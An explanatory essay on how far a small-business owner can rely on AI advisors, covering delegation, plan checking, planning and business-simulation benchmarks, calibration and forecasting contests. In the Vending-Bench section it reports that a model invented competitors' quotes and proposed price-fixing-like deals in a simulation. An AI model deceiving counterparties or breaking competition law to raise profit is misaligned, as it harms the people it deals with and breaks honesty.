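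Severe potential was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate potential for actions was more common, at about 1 in 113. The rate of moderate or severe potential was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%, and was less than 1% in those about software. It was about 1.2% for business and finance, according to a chart in Anthropic's summary, though the chart's figures for some topics are slightly higher than the paper's. The baker's questions about rent therefore seem less risky than her questions about her marriage, although her plan for a second shop may involve both.

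Signs that the user had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that the user had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. Users who regretted their actions had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, partly because those signs included expressions of regret. People who had acted on distorted beliefs still gave high ratings. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the advice served her goals.

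The severity ratings are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "mild" would meet that standard even if the human chose "moderate". Moderate and severe potential rose in user-feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the cause was the models, the mix of users or a greater willingness to discuss personal troubles.

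### Delegation and autonomy

The objection from autonomy is that some choices lose part of their value when somebody else makes them, even if the result is good. The baker finds out what an hour with her children is worth to her by weighing it against other things. If the advisor does the weighing, she may get a suitable plan without learning this. Keeping the final say doesn't fully answer the objection. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice to use something an AI has made does not give a person control over the action it carries out. If the advisor has set the goal and left out the options that don't serve it, the baker decides very little by approving the plan.

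But people have always handed decisions to others, often for good reasons. Someone who lets an accountant choose how to record the cost of an oven is no less free and has more time for what she cares about. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They do not consider deference or the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars, disempowering in itself, so long as people still see the world accurately and act on their own values. They also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

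Many people seem to want to divide the work with AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks ranging from travel booking to support in emotional distress. When answering in their own words, participants often favoured letting AI carry out much of a task while a person stayed involved, supervised it or kept final authority. They were less keen to automate a task when they feared losing the fulfilment of doing it. The data donors wanted something similar. Asked how AI should respond to subjective personal questions, 24 of the 52 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with their thinking and 6 leaned towards direction.

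The reply works best when people know what they are delegating and can take it back. The finding that donors misjudged their own habits counts against it, since people can't easily agree to a habit they haven't noticed. But people can lose track of how often they use AI without objecting to it, and about half the donors were content with how much they used it even after seeing the figures. Delegation seems sensible, rather than a loss of autonomy, when the person set the goal and would still endorse the arrangement if she saw it clearly. If the baker tells the advisor that an hour with her family is worth 12 to her and asks it to choose, she has delegated the whole calculation, but the stall it recommends still follows from her own values.

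She can also use a recommendation to find out what she wants. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about a coin flip's result reflected their existing preferences. If the advisor recommends the shop and she is disappointed, she has learned something about *v*.

### A rule for dividing the work

A person can hand over more of some parts of a plan than others. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites an older argument by Parasuraman and colleagues that the level of automation should be chosen for each function rather than for the system as a whole. For planning, a reasonable rule is to hand over a step completely only if the person can easily undo it, it depends on facts rather than values, and she alone would bear any loss. If a step fails one of these conditions, she should keep the part of the work that the condition concerns.

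When she can't undo a step, she should check the facts and approve it herself. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 2% of cases, and her time is worth 20 an hour. A wrong flour order costs her 50, so the average loss is 1 per order. Checking an order for three minutes would use the same amount of her time, so she might as well let an agent place the orders. A mistake about the lease could cost her 60,000, an average loss of 1,200, while a full day of reading takes time worth about 160. She should read the lease, as long as she would recognise the mistake.

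When a step in a plan depends on the planner's values, she should weigh the options herself. She can state her goals before she asks for advice, request options with their consequences, and have the advisor list what it assumed about her. If other people would bear part of the loss, they should have a say too, because she can't accept the risk on their behalf.

| Part of the plan | Can she undo it? | Do values decide it? | Who bears the loss? | What to hand over |
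|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly flour order | Mostly | Hardly | The baker | The whole task |
| Cash-flow forecast | Yes, until she acts on it | Hardly | The baker | The draft, with its assumptions listed |
| A trial month of Sunday opening | Yes | Largely | The baker, her staff and her family | The options and the likely takings |
| A five-year lease | Not cheaply | Partly | The baker, her family and her lender | A first reading and a list of questions |

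Researchers have not tested this rule. According to *Assistant or Actor?*, earlier work had not systematically examined how people change what they delegate to the same system when tasks differ in privacy, stakes and reversibility. People's preferences are also an uncertain guide. Participants in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues were more willing to delegate communication than most other activities, yet the clearest regrets in the Claude study came from people who had sent AI-drafted messages to those close to them. A message may be impossible to take back, so the rule would treat a letter to an estranged brother more like the lease than the flour.

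The second shop would take away 1,000 hours of the baker's time with her family over two years. Her partner and children would lose that time too, so she should talk to them before she gives the advisor a value for *v*.

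## Testing whether the advisor can make a plan that works

The baker has now talked to her family and told the advisor what an hour with them is worth to her. The advisor can use that figure to look for a plan that suits her goals, but the plan may still fail for a simple reason, such as needing a document in March that she can't get until May. If she writes the plan in a strict enough form, a short program can find a mistake like this, even if she doesn't know whether the shop will attract customers.

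### A plan that a program can check

Researchers in automated planning, a field older than language models, define a planning problem by a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Every action has *preconditions*, which must be true before anyone can take it, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions are true when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. If *s* is the state before an action, the state after it is

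*s*′ = *s* − (facts the action makes false) + (facts the action makes true).

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris and a package that has to reach London. The "drive" action can be used only if the truck is in one city and that city is connected to the next, and it changes the truck's location to the next city. One valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

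The baker's plan fits the same form. At the start of this invented version, she has agreed terms with the landlord but has no loan. Her goal is to have the second shop open.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the lease | Terms agreed | Has premises |
| Take out the loan | Has premises, no loan yet | Has a loan, cash in hand |
| Fit out the shop | Has premises, cash in hand | Kitchen ready, cash spent |
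| Get the licence | Kitchen ready | Has a licence |
| Hire two people | Cash in hand | Has staff |
| Open | Kitchen ready, has a licence, has staff | Second shop open |

The advisor proposes that she sign the lease, get the licence, take out the loan, fit out the shop, hire two people and open. A checker goes through the plan one step at a time. She can sign the lease because the terms are agreed, so the checker adds "has premises" to its list of facts. The licence requires "kitchen ready", which isn't on the list, so the checker stops and reports the step and the missing fact. Every item belongs in the plan, and many readers would have approved the order because it handles the paperwork early.

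### How small errors add up

Even a valid plan can go wrong when somebody carries it out. If a plan has ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

With 20 steps the chance falls to about 36%, so a plan can be likely to fail even when every step looks sound. To have a 90% chance of completing ten steps, the baker would need each one to succeed about 99% of the time.

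Real steps are seldom independent. The plan could succeed as often as 95% of the time if one cause, such as a builder going bankrupt, would ruin all ten steps together, but only 50% of the time if the failures never coincided. The 60% figure lies between these limits, so it is a warning about long plans more than a forecast for hers. She can also fix some errors. If she catches four in five in time, the failure rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and the plan's chance of success rises to about 90%.

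### From five blocks to 477

Early tests of language models on planning used very small problems. PlanBench, introduced by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues in 2023, includes Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, yet the models of the time could not reliably solve even simple ones. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but can suggest candidate plans and supply rough knowledge, provided that a separate, reliable program checks the result.

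Models released since then can solve much harder problems. Corrêa and colleagues took eight kinds of task from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, parcel delivery and lift control, and generated 45 new tasks of each kind so that the models could not have seen the answers. Some Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt at each task, without tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran conventional planning programs, including Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, and gave each one up to 30 minutes per task.

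They also replaced every meaningful name, such as "drive", with a random string. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but it removes the clues a language model could get from ordinary words.

| System | Solved of 360, ordinary names | Solved of 360, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
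| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. A system that made independent errors in 5% of steps would complete 200 steps without an error about once in 29,000 attempts, so these models must make far fewer errors or correct them before they answer.

Memory explains at most part of the result. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle, such as Sokoban, despite the random names. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds of task, and on those it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names than with ordinary ones.

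Language models can now plan unaided on problems of this type, but their plans should still be checked. Gemini failed 115 of the 360 tasks. When a conventional planner fails, it returns no plan, but a language model may return an invalid plan that looks much like a valid one. Gemini's performance also varied by type of task. It solved all 45 tasks that involved collecting spanners and tightening nuts, but only 16 of the 45 that involved coordinating planetary rovers. LAMA solved 34 of the rover tasks. Gemini also used far more computing power than the conventional planners, which often finish within seconds on one processor.

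The test gave each model a complete and exact list of rules, but nobody can give the baker's advisor a complete list. The test also accepted any valid plan, however wasteful, while the baker would like a good one.

### Trips with many conditions

Travel planning is closer to ordinary life, because a traveller states her wishes in plain language and a usable itinerary has to meet all of them. TravelPlanner, one of the best-known tests, has 1,225 requests. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a plan passes only if it meets all 13 of the test's conditions. Five are "hard" conditions, such as staying within the budget, and eight are common-sense conditions, such as not repeating places. *TREK* (2026), a later travel benchmark, reports that an early system built on GPT-4 Turbo passed 0.6% of the time. It also cites NATURAL PLAN, a test in which every model scored below 5% on trips to ten cities.

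Better methods have raised scores, but systems still fail on many difficult requests. *HiMAP-Travel* reports that, on TravelPlanner requests with at least five active conditions, a standard agent that alternates reasoning with database searches had a pass rate of 2.1%, while its own system, which divides the work among several agents, had a pass rate of 36.8%.

*WorldTravel* (2026) is a harder test that also compares models with people. It has 150 trips in five European cities, with an average of more than 15 linked conditions each. For example, changing a museum visit may make the traveller late for lunch, which then affects the train. GPT-5.2, the best model tested with text, produced a workable plan 32.67% of the time, while people managed 77.86% on a sample of 30 trips. GPT-5.2's workable plans came about as close to the best possible plan as people's did (roughly 85% for both), so its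 main weakness was satisfying every condition at once. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap in producing workable plans may have narrowed.

The violations also show why the ten-step calculation is only a guide. GPT-5.2's constraint-violation rate was about 22%. If each of 15 conditions failed independently at that rate, only about 2% of its plans would have worked. About a third worked, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the plans. An itinerary with one visible error is worth checking much more closely for others.

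### Proposing, checking and revising

Kambhampati and colleagues call their method of combining a language model with outside checkers "LLM-Modulo". In outline, it works as follows:

1. A person, or a model working with one, writes down the starting facts, the rules for each action and the goal.
2. The language model proposes a plan.
3. A separate program tests the plan against the rules. There may be several such programs, for example one for the order of steps and another for the budget.
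4. If the plan fails, the program returns the exact fault, such as "step 2 requires a finished kitchen".
5. The model revises the plan and submits it again, until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

If the checker is reliable, every plan that passes is valid under the written rules. But the model may not find a valid plan, even if one exists.

In the baker's case, the advisor fixes the problem with the licence by moving that step after the fitting-out. The checker then rejects the hiring step, because the fitting-out has spent the cash. The advisor moves hiring forward, and the new order (lease, loan, hire, fit out, licence, open) passes. But the plan is foolish, since the baker would pay two people for weeks before they had an oven to work with. The checker misses this because the table doesn't record that wages use up cash. With that effect added, she can afford either the staff or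 the kitchen but not both, so no order of steps will work without a larger loan.

Experiments on travel plans suggest that checking can help a lot. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), refining plans against all the conditions raised the final pass rate on TravelPlanner from 20% to 45%. Refining them against only the budget raised the rate from 25% to 35%, but the share of common-sense conditions met fell from about 89% to 81%. Some budget repairs had evidently damaged other parts of the plan, which is a good reason to retest the whole plan after every change. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the final pass rates are all multiples of 5%, as they would be in a sample of only 20 plans.

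Criticism may help less when it comes from the model that wrote the plan. *TravelEval* (2026) found that models did not do significantly better with Reflexion, a technique in which a model comments on its own earlier attempt and tries again, than with direct answers. A model that overlooked the inspector when writing the plan can easily overlook him again when reviewing it.

People can also check a model's plans, but this can make the model look more capable than it is. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a criticism that some apparent successes depended on users repeating their prompts until they saw a plan they liked. If the baker rejects four faulty plans and accepts the fifth, she has supplied much of the planning skill herself, and she needs to know enough to recognize that the first four are faulty.

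### What the checker misses

A checker can test whether a plan follows from its written assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true. If the table lists a finished kitchen as enough for a licence, and the council also requires a new extractor duct, the plan will pass but the shop will not open. The same applies if the landlord's agreement to the terms was only a friendly remark, or if the street is due to close for roadworks. The table also leaves out customers, so the checker cannot test whether the shop will have any.

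Language models can help write the rules, which saves time but can introduce mistakes. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models turn plain descriptions into PDDL, and uses a planner to confirm that the result runs. But PDDL that runs can still describe the shop incorrectly. The table itself may be the most useful part of the exercise for the baker, because she can take each precondition to someone who knows, such as the council, the bank or the landlord, and ask whether it is true and whether anything is missing.

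### Running a simulated business

Business simulations test plans over a longer period, in which early decisions limit later ones. The AI usually acts as an agent in these tests, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well it would perform as an advisor.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but every model had some runs that went wrong. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist and sent emails announcing that the business had closed. When the daily charges continued, it sent an "emergency" complaint about fees after the closure. One false belief about the state of the business made all its later steps useless.

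Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version from the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and the score is the bank balance at the end. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its own description of the benchmark, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The best model made about a quarter of that amount, which was calculated rather than measured from people playing the game.

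The balance also doesn't show how a model made its money, so a checker that looks only at cash would miss misconduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and that it proposed arrangements similar to price-fixing even though it had earlier noted that price-fixing could break American competition law.

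*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding baseline. Its simulation, which uses a real company's sales records, puts one model in charge of 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 days. Orders take about three days to arrive, and each visit to refill a machine costs 35 yuan. The baseline is a fixed set of stock-control rules, partly based on a method from 1951. It estimates demand from the past 30 days, balances lost sales against the cost of unsold stock, and refills the machines weekly.

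| System | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Growth in assets per dollar spent on running the model (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 1,117 |
| Fixed rules | 211 | not applicable |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 1,920 |

All 15 runs, three per model, made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules, and it did so in all three of its runs. Kimi's results varied so much that one run was little help in predicting the next. The comparison used one simulated world, and Shi and colleagues did not test its assumptions about how customers respond to prices and weather, so the ranking may not carry over to other businesses.

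The failures are more informative for a planner than the ranking. In one run, Kimi found 4,701 items in the warehouse and tried to send out 49 batches, but the simulator rejected them all because the particular products were not in stock. Like the baker's licence mistake, this was an action taken before its precondition was true. In a DeepSeek run, a worker visited a machine on two consecutive days, although the machine had earned a gross profit of only about 5 yuan between the visits, far less than the second visit cost. GLM-5.3-Flash could correct a mistake in its plan but later repeated it. It requested more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the request after a rejection, and made the original request again five days later.

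The success of the fixed rules suggests a different way to use an advisor for routine work. The baker could ask it to help her write a rule for ordering flour. She could then test the rule on last year's sales and follow it, instead of asking the advisor for a new judgement 40 times a week.

Andon Labs has also tested an agent in a real shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, to manage the shop and its two employees. Soon after the shop opened, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. After five months, $60,000 remained and a visiting reporter found no other customers, according to Slashdot's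 *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes SFGATE. One shop cannot show whether a human manager would have done better there, and the field trials of business advice, which compare groups of firms, are better evidence on that question. But this shop shows that an agent can complete the steps of opening, including hiring staff and filling the shelves, without finding anything that enough people want to buy.

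### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes "time horizons" for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 16-hour horizon therefore succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person two working days. People sometimes cite these horizons as evidence that AI can handle long plans, but a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work for 16 hours without a mistake.

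Most of METR's tasks involve software, where a program can often check the result immediately and the model can try again. The baker's plan takes perhaps 60 hours of her own work over four months, and much of the remaining time is spent waiting for a bank, a builder and an inspector who may change their minds. She cannot redo the lease to test another approach.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most important steps. If failures accumulated at a constant rate, as in the ten-step calculation, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 95% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Real failures may follow another pattern, but the horizon is always shorter when the user needs more reliability. Horizon estimates above 16 hours are also unreliable with METR's current tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). A rising horizon is good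 evidence of progress on software work, but little evidence that a model can plan the baker's second shop.

### A test for any advisor

The baker can learn more from a small test of her own, with questions she already knows the answers to. She should ask each question in a new conversation, so that the advisor can't use its earlier answers.

She asks the advisor how soon she can open, using invented conditions with a known answer. The bank pays out the loan three weeks after she signs the lease. She can order the oven only when she has the money, and it takes eight weeks to arrive. Fitting it takes one week, and the inspector then needs two. Hiring takes four weeks and can begin as soon as the loan arrives. The earliest she can open is 3 + 8 + 1 + 2 = 14 weeks after signing. An advisor that answers 18 has wrongly added the four weeks of hiring, which can happen while she waits for the oven.

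She changes one premise and asks again. If hiring takes 12 weeks instead of four, it becomes the slowest part, and the answer is 3 + 12 = 15. If she mentions that the shop will sell rye bread, the answer should remain 14. Then she adds that the bank will lend only after she has a licence. Now the loan requires the licence, the licence requires the kitchen, and the kitchen requires the loan, so no plan can work. A poor advisor will still produce a confident timetable, while a good one will point out the circle and may suggest a way to break it, such as renting the oven.

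She should try about ten such variations. If the advisor gets a few wrong, she has enough reason to check every timetable it gives her. Ten right answers are encouraging, but an advisor that fails 26% of the time would still get all ten right about one time in 20.

Finally, she asks which step of her real plan is most likely to fail, why, and what she would notice first. A useful answer is specific enough to check. "Unexpected costs" is too general because it would be true of any business. If the advisor says that the inspector may require a new duct and the lease doesn't allow her to alter the outside wall, she can read the lease and ring the council that afternoon. She then tells the advisor that this step has failed, asks for a new plan, and checks that no later step still depends on the failed one. If the advisor adds that the council has a 20% chance of refusing, she can't check that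 number by rereading the plan, and whether to believe it depends on the advisor's calibration.

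## Testing whether the advisor's stated odds can be believed

The baker's advisor gives her second shop an 80% chance of success, which implies an average gain of 20,000. She can check the 80% against how often the advisor's earlier 80% claims came true, but not by rereading the plan or ringing the council.

### A record of 20 claims

Suppose the advisor gave 20 earlier small shops an 80% chance of success, and 11 of them (55%) succeeded. (This record is invented, like the baker's other figures.) If her shop also has a 55% chance, she will lose 5,000 on average by opening it.

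Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each claim had an 80% chance of coming true and the results were independent, 11 or fewer of the 20 would come true only about 1% of the time. Luck becomes more plausible if several shops failed for the same reason, such as a factory closing whose workers were their main customers.

The record is much weaker evidence that the true rate is below her break-even point of 60%. With 11 successes out of 20, a standard 95% range for the true rate is about 34% to 74%. Opening would lose her 26,000 on average at 34% and gain her 14,000 at 74%. She would need about 380 claims to know the rate to within five percentage points. So she has good reason not to count on a gain of 20,000, but the record doesn't settle whether she should open.

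Forecasters often sum up such a record with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, traces scoring rules of this kind to work by Brier on weather forecasts in 1950. The advisor's score is

(11 × 0.2² + 9 × 0.8²) ÷ 20 = 0.31.

Lower is better. If the advisor had given 55% each time, its score would have been

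(11 × 0.45² + 9 × 0.55²) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.25.

A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question also scores 0.25, which is better than the advisor scored with its stated 80%. The advisor's two scores differ by 0.0625 before rounding, which is the square of the 25-point gap between the 80% it stated and the 55% that came true.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome removes an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose an advisor's best estimate is 55%. If its developers penalise it by the unsquared gap, it can expect an average penalty of 0.495 for reporting 55% but only 0.45 for reporting 100%, so it does better by exaggerating. If they square the gap, the expected penalty for reporting 100% is still 0.45, but the penalty for reporting 55% falls to about 0.25. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains that a scoring rule is *proper* if nobody can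 expect a better score by reporting something other than their real belief.

Brier scores can be compared only when they come from the same questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, reports scores between 0.074 and 0.115 for the median forecasts of expert human forecasters on three sets of questions from a test called ForecastBench. The baker's advisor scored much worse, but the report calls ForecastBench relatively easy, and the survival of a small shop may be much harder to predict.

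### Telling good sites from bad

A calibrated advisor can still be useless, like the one that gives every baker the same 60% chance of success. To be useful, an advisor must also tell likely successes from unlikely ones, an ability forecasters call *discrimination* or *resolution*.

A baker might have 100 possible sites for a bakery. Fifty are good, with a 90% chance of success, and 50 are weak, with a 30% chance, so 60% would succeed overall. The baker opens wherever the advisor's stated odds of success are above 60%.

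| Advisor | Odds for good sites | Odds for weak sites | Brier score | Baker's average gain per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Sharp | 90% | 30% | 0.15 | 15,000 |
| Boastful | 99% | 70% | 0.23 | 0 |

The flat advisor is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her choose. The boastful advisor separates the sites as well as the sharp one, but it overstates both figures, so she opens at every site and gains nothing on average.

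If a long enough record shows that the boastful advisor's "70%" comes true 30% of the time and its "99%" comes true 90% of the time, she can translate its figures and choose as well as she would with the sharp advisor. No translation will help with the flat advisor. When she compares advisors, she should therefore check both whether the percentages were right and whether success was more common when the stated odds were higher.

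The Brier score reflects both qualities, but it doesn't take her threshold into account. The boastful advisor scores slightly better than the flat one, although both leave her with the same average gain. *Forecasting* notes that scoring rules can be designed to match the decision the forecast is meant to inform. The baker can do a simple version of this by working out how much money each advisor's past forecasts would have made or lost her.

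### How sure language models claim to be

A language model can give a percentage for its answer to a factual question, such as whether the lease lets the baker leave after two years, or for a prediction about a future event. Factual questions are easier to study because researchers can check the answers immediately.

The evidence is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be correct. The baker rarely has a list of possible answers to offer her advisor, so good calibration on multiple-choice questions should reassure her only a little.

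*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns the patterns in a very large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's mathematics implies that the model will get at least about 20% of all those birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. The rent on one street or the habits of one landlord will also appear rarely, if at all. An advisor without access to the planner's documents is therefore likely to be least reliable on the local details that the plan depends on.

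Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know". If two models know equally much and only one always guesses, that one will score higher. In a small example from the paper, DeepSeek-V3 was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Human ratings can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

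A different marking scheme would change the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%, by the same formula as the baker's break-even point. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty. They think adding a few tests for hallucination would achieve little while the tests that dominate the rankings still reward guessing.

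Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues trained models to state a confidence with each answer. A model earned a point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between its confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27 points if it claimed 90% confidence, and 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 if it claimed 60%. This training improved calibration without making the answers less accurate, whereas ordinary training on right and wrong answers made calibration worse. The method needs questions whose answers can be checked, so it doesn't show that a model trained this way would give reliable odds on a plan for a bakery.

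Even a model with a good sense of its own uncertainty may not convey it to the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations were reworded to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

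The baker should ask for a percentage rather than infer the odds from the tone or length of a reply. She can then repeat the question in several new conversations. If the answers are 80%, 55% and 70%, the advisor has no stable estimate, and she shouldn't treat any one figure as precise. She can also ask, in a separate conversation, for the chance that the shop will fail, which should be about 20% if the chance of success is 80%. Passing these tests is only weak evidence that the odds are right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

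### Contests with skilled forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting public events. Researchers usually compare them with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

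ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions concern published figures, such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate how likely they are. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

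Finding Cassi's system statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters does not show that they are equally accurate. The test gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would often show a gap that large by chance, but a real, modest difference could produce the same result. The institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warns that the statistical method it uses to compare them with newer systems grows less reliable over time.

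In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected to the claim, though the company has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It noted that the superforecasters in the 2024 sample had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier trials had found that teams do better than individuals. The company also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices, which ForecastBench shows them for market questions. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

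An analysis by Dominus (2026) gives the suspicion some support. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the market price they had received. None clearly beat the price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since some of the hundreds of forecasters would look better than the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the human experts didn't clearly beat the price either. This is the most important doubt about ForecastBench for the baker, because there is no market price for the survival of her second shop, and an advisor that depends on such prices would have nothing to copy.

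The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. The AI systems can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros into one team forecast and those of the ten best AI systems into another. Its head-to-head score compares the probabilities the two teams assigned to the actual outcomes, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

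| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave the right answer about 41% when the Pros gave it 50%. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 49.9%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Neither of the 2026 rounds supports Good Judgment's earlier argument, which cited the Pros' large lead in these contests as further evidence against parity.

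Individual Pros kept more of an advantage, with four of the ten beating every bot in the summer round. The combined forecasts of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which was also worse than a selected team. The baker may therefore do better by using a few chatbots with good records than by averaging the answers of every chatbot she can find.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems took second and fifth place. As Hindustan Times points out, the Cup's entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and its questions cover only about four months. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours, by his own estimate, for a couple of thousand dollars.

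These results make a good case for using AI forecasts about public events over the next few months. AI forecasts can also be much cheaper and faster. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The results are weaker evidence about the baker's 80%. The winning systems combine models with special methods for searching and checking. Ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based partly on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. The baker's question is also private, and its answer won't be known for two years.

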